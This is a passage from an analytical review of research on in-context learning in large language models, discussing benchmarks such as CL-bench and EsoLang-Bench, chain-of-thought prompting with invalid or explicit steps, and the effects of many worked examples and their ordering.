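Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that the choice of symbols matters. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from an invented grammar in a prompt, without instructions, and checked whether each model considered new grammatical strings more probable than strings with errors. Results differed widely between models and depended on which tokens spelled out the language. Fine-tuning on the same strings worked better for new strings from the same grammar and was much less sensitive to the tokens. On strings from other grammars, both methods worked equally well, but only if the grammar was close to the original. The largest of these models has 13 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the best systems.

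Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.1 (2025), in *RASHID*. They put ten languages into a letter cipher and presented each as an unknown language. GPT-5.1 couldn't undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions, so it had to rely on the materials in the prompt, which included dictionary entries, three translated examples and notes on grammar. These materials improved translation into English but hardly helped with translation into the unknown language. Even with all of them, only 11.9% of the translations into English, and 1% of those in the other direction, scored better than the worst possible rating for errors. The model did far better on the same languages without the cipher.

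More of the evidence comes from prompts that describe a task than from prompts that demonstrate one. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks based on new material, such as the laws of an invented country. GPT-5.1 did best, but it solved only 23.7% even with this material in the prompt. Without the material, it solved less than 1%, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), so nearly all its successes depended on what it learned from the prompt. Because the prompts contain explanations and documents, they test in-context learning in the broad sense.

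In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma (2026) gave five leading models 80 programming problems in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The top models solved all the problems in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the obscure languages ranged from 0% to 11%, and examples didn't close the gap. These languages are rare in training data, though not absent from it. Models can also fail to combine familiar parts. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports that models could build an automaton for a familiar rule about the position of a letter, but not when the task added an unfamiliar restriction on the order of letters.

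Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing, prompts containing a walk through words arranged in a line or a grid. The models had some success when the words formed a line and the task was to move one or two steps along it, but their accuracy fell sharply on a grid. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates, the Gemini models learned the rule from the examples almost perfectly. They could learn a rule about a new structure, but often couldn't work out the structure from the walk in a form they could use.

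*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports a very different result for a transformer trained only on artificial sequences from a wide range of randomly chosen sources. With its weights fixed, the model predicted Wikipedia text in six languages better and better as it read more, up to a million bytes. It also learned to count with carries and to add approximately. It can't have been recalling English, because its training data contained none. It still predicted less well than ordinary language models, and its training was designed to make it learn from context. The result shows that a transformer can learn a good deal from the prompt alone, but not that training on ordinary text produces the same ability.

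### When can a combination of known tasks succeed?

If models mostly combine what they learned in training, it matters which combinations they can reach. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) addresses this using the Bayesian account of task recognition, in which a task's weight is proportional to how common it was in training. A task that never occurred in training is outside the training "support", so its weight stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

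The error on a supported task has one part that shrinks roughly as $e^{-\alpha N}$ with *N* demonstrations and another that comes from the model being an imperfect Bayesian predictor. The rate α depends on how well the demonstrations rule out the most similar competing task. For example, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only "largest city". In a test of naming the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B was 60.2% accurate with eight distinctive examples and 20.2% accurate with eight ambiguous ones.

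A model can recognize a familiar task even when the instruction is unfamiliar. If a prompt consistently writes × where it means +, the misleading symbol does a fixed amount of harm, which enough examples can outweigh. If every example uses a different wrong symbol, the harm can grow as fast as the evidence. In line with this, Qwen3-235B's probabilities for the correct digits of three-digit sums stabilized as examples with × accumulated, but kept fluctuating with mixed symbols, even near 50 examples.

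A task with zero weight can still succeed if a plan breaks it into *K* supported steps, $f_{K-1} \circ \dots \circ f_0$, and the model carries out each step separately. The errors then add up to at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(\beta_k\, e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_k$ reflects the difficulty of step *k* apart from the number of demonstrations, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's own error on that step. With three steps, eight demonstrations, every $\beta_k$ equal to 1 and every $\varepsilon_k$ equal to 0, the bound is about 5% if all three rates are 0.5. If one rate drops to 0.1 because the examples don't make that step clear, the bound rises to about 49%.

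Tong, Zeng and Zhang tested this on seven-digit addition with Llama 3.2 3B, which they had trained on six-digit addition. One plan used only operations they had trained the model to do, such as adding six-digit numbers, adding single digits and multiplying by ten. The other plan included seven-digit additions, and the model did worse with it than when it answered directly. This agrees with the theory, but it is unsurprising that a plan fails when the model can't do its steps.

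The theory assumes that someone supplies the plan and that every demonstration shows the intermediate results. It therefore doesn't cover the ☆ prompt, where 3 ☆ 5 = 16 shows neither the sum, 8, nor the instruction to double it. The model has to infer that the task is addition followed by doubling.

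## When the prompt shows the steps, does the model follow them?

A prompt can also state the method openly, as in this version of the ☆ prompt:

```
3 ☆ 5: 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 × 2 = 16. Answer: 16
2 ☆ 4: 2 + 4 = 6, and 6 × 2 = 12. Answer: 12
7 ☆ 2:
```

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps written before an answer. If the demonstrations in a prompt include chains of thought, the model will usually write its own for the query.

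If the steps raise accuracy, they may have helped in any of three ways. The model may have picked up the format of writing down intermediate results before answering, which helps in itself because the model can use earlier results in later steps. The steps may also have prompted the model to recall knowledge of the topic, in this case addition and multiplication. Or the model may have learned the method, adding and then doubling, and applied it to 7 and 2. Only learning the method counts as procedure learning, and it is easier here than before because the model doesn't have to infer the method from results.

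### Broken steps and explicit algorithms

One way to separate the method from the format is to make the steps invalid but keep their form. Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, mainly with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. In one of their problems, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid chain adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. Their invalid chain subtracts 32 from 42 to get the sisters' difference of 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

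With invalid chains like this, the model kept more than 80% of the performance it had with valid ones, and it still produced coherent reasoning. The steps' relevance to the question and sensible order mattered more than their validity. The model evidently didn't copy the demonstrated method, which would have given wrong answers. But it could already solve word problems about chocolates, so it had little need for a method from the demonstrations.

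Steps have more influence when they are very explicit. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Hattie Zhou, Azade Nova and colleagues (2022) wrote out every operation of an algorithm, including those people usually skip. For 128 + 367, such a prompt would state that 8 + 7 = 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1, then that 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the digit is 9 and the carry is 0, and so on. The demonstrations used numbers of up to five digits, but OpenAI's Codex could then add numbers of up to 19 digits with high accuracy. It made about a ninth as many errors as it did with the best earlier prompting method.

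Matching whole problems does not easily explain this result, because the sums were much longer than any in the prompt. The model must have repeated the steps more often than the examples did. But its training data contained many examples of carrying, so the prompt may mainly have made the model apply a known method more reliably.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found much less success with block stacking in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus worked examples of how to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. The method is the same for three blocks as for twenty, so a model that had learned it should build taller stacks by repeating it. But the examples helped only when they were very specific to the type of problem, and the benefit quickly shrank once the stacks were taller than those in the prompt.

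The failures on taller stacks show that worked examples didn't reliably give these models a general method, but the models are all old, and newer ones may do better.

### Up to 128 worked solutions

These prompts had only a handful of examples, and a model might need many more to learn a method. Chung and colleagues used up to 128 worked solutions, mostly to school competition problems in geometry and number theory. They also used DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. A worked geometry solution can be about 30 times longer than an example for classifying bank customers' questions, so even a long prompt can't hold many more than 128.

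One study compared ordinary models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family. On classification tasks, the ordinary models improved steadily with more demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, extra worked solutions had unstable effects on their performance and often hurt it, even for the 70B Llama model. The reasoning models mostly improved.

The improvement was not always steady. Qwen3-14B scored about 66% on geometry with 16 demonstrations, 65% with 64, and 73% with 128.

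Chung and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning models' written thinking, which they believe lets these models extract procedures from the demonstrations. When they turned thinking off in Qwen3-14B, its geometry score with 128 demonstrations fell from 73.1% to 65.8%. But thinking also helps with mathematics when there are no demonstrations, so this drop doesn't show that thinking helps the model use them. A fairer test would check whether turning thinking off lowers the score more with 128 demonstrations than with none.

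Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less in its thinking segment with 128 demonstrations than with 16, but was more accurate. It may have learned the methods from the demonstrations and had less to work out, or it may only have imitated the terse style of textbook solutions.

### Repeating the wrong solution

Their most direct test of whether the model absorbs procedures resembles the broken chains. They kept every geometry question and its correct answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first problem. A demonstration about the area of a circle might come with steps for finding an angle in a triangle, followed by the correct area.

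| Model | Solutions in the prompt | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6% | 67.0% | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | First one repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2% | 73.1% | +6.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | First one repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% | +3.6 |

The drops at 128 demonstrations are 1.25 and 2.51 percentage points, or 6 and 12 fewer correct answers on the 479-problem geometry test. Chung and colleagues describe these drops as clear and conclude that the models use the steps, but drops this small could easily happen by chance. Reordering the same 128 demonstrations could change Qwen3-14B's score by just as much.

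The results in the last column suggest the opposite. Qwen3-8B kept almost nine tenths of its gain from extra demonstrations when nearly all of the solutions were irrelevant, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. Most of the smaller model's gain therefore didn't come from the match between problems and methods. The extra answers may have shown how to write an answer. The scoring required an exact match with the reference, so a model could lose points for an unexpected form.

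The test also removes topic knowledge, because a prompt that repeats one solution mentions far fewer theorems and techniques than a prompt with 128 different solutions. Even a large drop could therefore come from losing this knowledge rather than the method. Shuffling the solutions among the problems would keep the topic knowledge and break only the link between each problem and its method.

These problems come from MATH, a public collection from 2021, and use standard school methods, all of which very likely appeared in the models' training data. If correct solutions did help, they might do so by cueing a method the model had already learned.

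### Similar problems as examples

If worked examples help because the model finds and reuses the ones most like the query, choosing similar examples should help. Chung and colleagues tested this by using a separate model to turn each question into a vector, then ranking the candidate examples by how similar their questions were to the query. They built prompts from the most similar or least similar examples and averaged the results over five models.

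On the bank customers' questions, similar examples worked better, as the retrieval hypothesis predicts. On geometry, number theory and the detective stories, similar examples worked worse than dissimilar ones or the original, unselected set. Chung and colleagues explain that two problems can be worded alike but need different methods, so the solutions to similar problems may mislead the model.

This is good evidence against one kind of matching, in which the model reuses the solution whose question looks most like the query, but it doesn't rule out matching on the method. The label lookup that Gao and Gao traced compares classes the model has computed, not words, and a model could similarly look for solutions that use the technique it has identified for the query. The examples were selected only for similar questions, so their solutions might not use that technique. The selected examples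 would also tend to be less varied than an unselected set. Selecting examples by their *solutions* would help separate these explanations.

### The order of the examples

Chung and colleagues also put the same demonstrations in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. The order made little difference on classification tasks in long prompts, but on reasoning tasks it made more difference as the number of demonstrations grew, in both ordinary and reasoning models.

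They regard this as a sign of learning, since students also do better when a textbook introduces ideas gradually. To measure how gradual an order is, they represent each demonstration, including its solution, as a vector $e_i$ and calculate the angle by which the path turns at each one:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}\right)$$

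The sum of these angles is the curvature of the order. Suppose four demonstrations lie on a straight line at points 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 has no turns, so its curvature is 0°. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 reverses direction twice, so its curvature is 360°. Across three kinds of mathematics problems, orders with lower curvature tended to give higher accuracy. The correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55.

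The researchers then arranged the same geometry demonstrations in smooth and abrupt orders. Both orders kept similar demonstrations near each other, so the comparison isn't simply between grouped and scattered examples.

| Model | Order | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Smooth | 66.6% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Abrupt | 66.4% | 66.8% | 66.6% | 71.8% |
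| GPT-5.2 | Original | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Smooth | 80.4% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Abrupt | 72.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 74.5% |

The smooth order was better in every column, and the same was true on number theory. But its advantage doesn't always grow with the number of demonstrations. In Qwen3-14B, the advantage was small with 16 demonstrations and larger with 64 or 128, while in GPT-5.2 it fell from 7.7 points to 0.6.

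It's also unclear why an order effect should count as evidence that the model learns a method. People learn better from a good sequence, but many learning algorithms give the same result whatever the order of the data. GPT-3's bias towards the most recent label also made it sensitive to order, and that bias isn't a procedure. A model that matches examples could likewise be affected by which ones come last or appear next to each other.

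### Whose solutions work best?

If models learn methods from worked solutions, they should learn more from better solutions. Chung and colleagues found that models often did better with their own solutions than with those in the dataset. They sampled ten solutions from a model for each training problem and built separate prompts from the solutions with right answers and those with wrong answers. Qwen3 made too few mistakes to provide a full set of wrong solutions, so for that model they used the first sample whether or not it was right.

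Solutions the model wrote itself worked better than the dataset's, even when some of their final answers were wrong. They also worked better than a stronger model's solutions, and the advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. Chung and colleagues conclude that a model learns best from steps it can easily understand.

A model can choose the right method and still get the wrong answer through an arithmetic slip. But it can hardly learn a new method from solutions it wrote without help. The more natural explanation is that demonstrations in the model's own style let it keep solving problems in its usual way, while textbook solutions lead it to use a style it handles less well.

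### Do strong models still use worked examples?

The GPT-5.2 scores in the table raise the question of whether strong models need worked examples for this kind of task at all. With the demonstrations in their original order, GPT-5.2 scored the same on geometry with 128 as with 16, but its score on the detective stories rose from 80.5% to 85.7%. The extra examples may have shown the model how to use evidence from a long narrative, or just what sort of answer to give.

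Other evidence from 2025 suggests that models learn little from worked examples of familiar mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that such examples didn't improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5 models compared with an instruction to reason step by step. The examples mainly helped the models write answers in the expected format. Using solutions from stronger models as examples didn't help either, and further analysis suggested the models largely ignored the examples. DeepSeek-AI (2025) likewise reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that demonstrations lowered that model's performance, and recommended describing the problem directly.

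That seems to conflict with Chung and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 improved as they added demonstrations. But a model can do worse with a few demonstrations than with none and then improve as the number rises, so both results could be right.

Written steps can also make a model less flexible, as de Wynter found with unfamiliar inputs.

None of this shows that strong models can't follow a demonstrated method. If a model can already solve a problem, its accuracy will look the same whether or not it uses the method in the prompt. A test therefore needs problems that require a method the model doesn't already have.

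### New rules and procedures in writing

CL-bench comes closer to this by supplying new material in writing. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, asked experts to write 500 long contexts with several tasks each. The experts invented some of the material, such as a programming language with its own syntax. They altered other material, such as a scientific definition, or took it from obscure and recent documents. Each context, with its tasks and scoring criteria, took about 20 hours to prepare. About half of the tasks depend on solutions to earlier ones.

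In one test, the prompt contains the manual for an invented drone delivery system. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that doesn't exist. The model should refuse to use that function and write a safe procedure using the documented functions. Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly, but its procedure left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four requirements.

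A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and tasks average 16.6 requirements. GPT-5.1 graded the solutions, and human annotators judged its grading more than 90% accurate on a sample of 100 solutions. That accuracy is enough to show that most solutions fail, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a point or two.

In February 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best score of the ten models at 23.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. More reasoning helped only a little, since GPT-5.1 still solved 21.2% on a low reasoning setting.

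Scores from July 2026 are only slightly higher. 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of Tencent's model Hy3, gives 24.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for Hy3. The figures come from Tencent, which also helped create the benchmark. Tencent's previous model, HY 2.0, scored 17.2%. The July scores predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show what the best systems can do now.

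Nearly all of these successes depend on the context, but that doesn't always make them procedure learning. One requirement is to report the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as given in one of the sources, which the model can do by finding the figure and copying it. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge as new but the reasoning abilities as the model's own.

### Applying rules and inferring laws

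CL-bench also lets researchers compare following a stated procedure with discovering a rule. In three of its four categories, the context states the knowledge, rules or procedures the model needs. In the fourth, the model has to find patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment.

| Category | Average input, in tokens | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 8,300 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
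| Systems of rules | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures | 8,500 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Discovery and simulation | 16,700 | 18.1% | 11.7% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws from data is harder for models than applying stated rules. The averages are consistent with this, but the fourth category also has the longest inputs, and every model did worse as inputs got longer. The category also mixes quite different tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than it solved in any of the other three categories as a whole, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. The category's average is low because of the tasks based on observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and simulations, where most models scored below 11%.

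One experimental context has data on electrons that spiral through a magnetic field. A model that knows textbook physics can recognise which law applies and take the numbers from the data, without having to discover the law. That is closer to task recognition than to learning, so we shouldn't conclude that GPT-5.1 finds laws more easily than it follows rules.

The differences among the tasks with stated rules are just as large. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks about regulations, and no model solved less than 29%. Most models scored below 15% on invented mathematical systems. The regulations are laid out like a reference manual, so a model can often find the relevant provision and apply it once, while a mathematical proof needs many steps that must each follow the new definitions. Scores were also much lower on legal tasks that required professional judgement about a complicated case instead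 of a specific provision, by more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. Models therefore seem to do best when following the rules is closest to looking something up, though the tasks also differ in topic and requirements.

### Rules that models can state but don't follow

CL-bench's scores make models look worse at using the context than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every requirement. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but fully solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If each task had 16 requirements, a model with an independent 91% chance of meeting each one would solve only 22% of the tasks.

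GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement in each of 281 tasks. Three quarters of these misses concerned a local rule about how to answer, such as a format, an order of steps or a special case, rather than a fact. In one example, the user asks the model to find anomalies in a stream of events, and the context says that if an event number is missing, the log must contain a particular warning. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the warning fails the task even though it understood the data.

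Finding relevant passages doesn't solve this problem. The researchers tried twelve methods that searched the context, reorganised it or checked the answer, and none raised the score by more than a point. Although 96% of the local rules could be traced to the context, about 77% couldn't be inferred from the user's question, so a search based on the question could easily miss them.

The researchers then had GPT-5.1 list the rules in the context before answering, check its draft against the list, and fix any violations. The model never saw the scoring criteria, but its lists covered 94% of the requirements about local rules. This procedure raised its score from 22.6% to 28.1%. Using lists made for other tasks lowered the score below its starting point, and the same amount of general self-criticism did not improve it, so the benefit came from the specific rules and not just from extra computation.

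GPT-5.1 could therefore extract most of the rules from the context when asked, but did not reliably follow them when answering. Even when given the list of rules, it failed more than 70% of the tasks.
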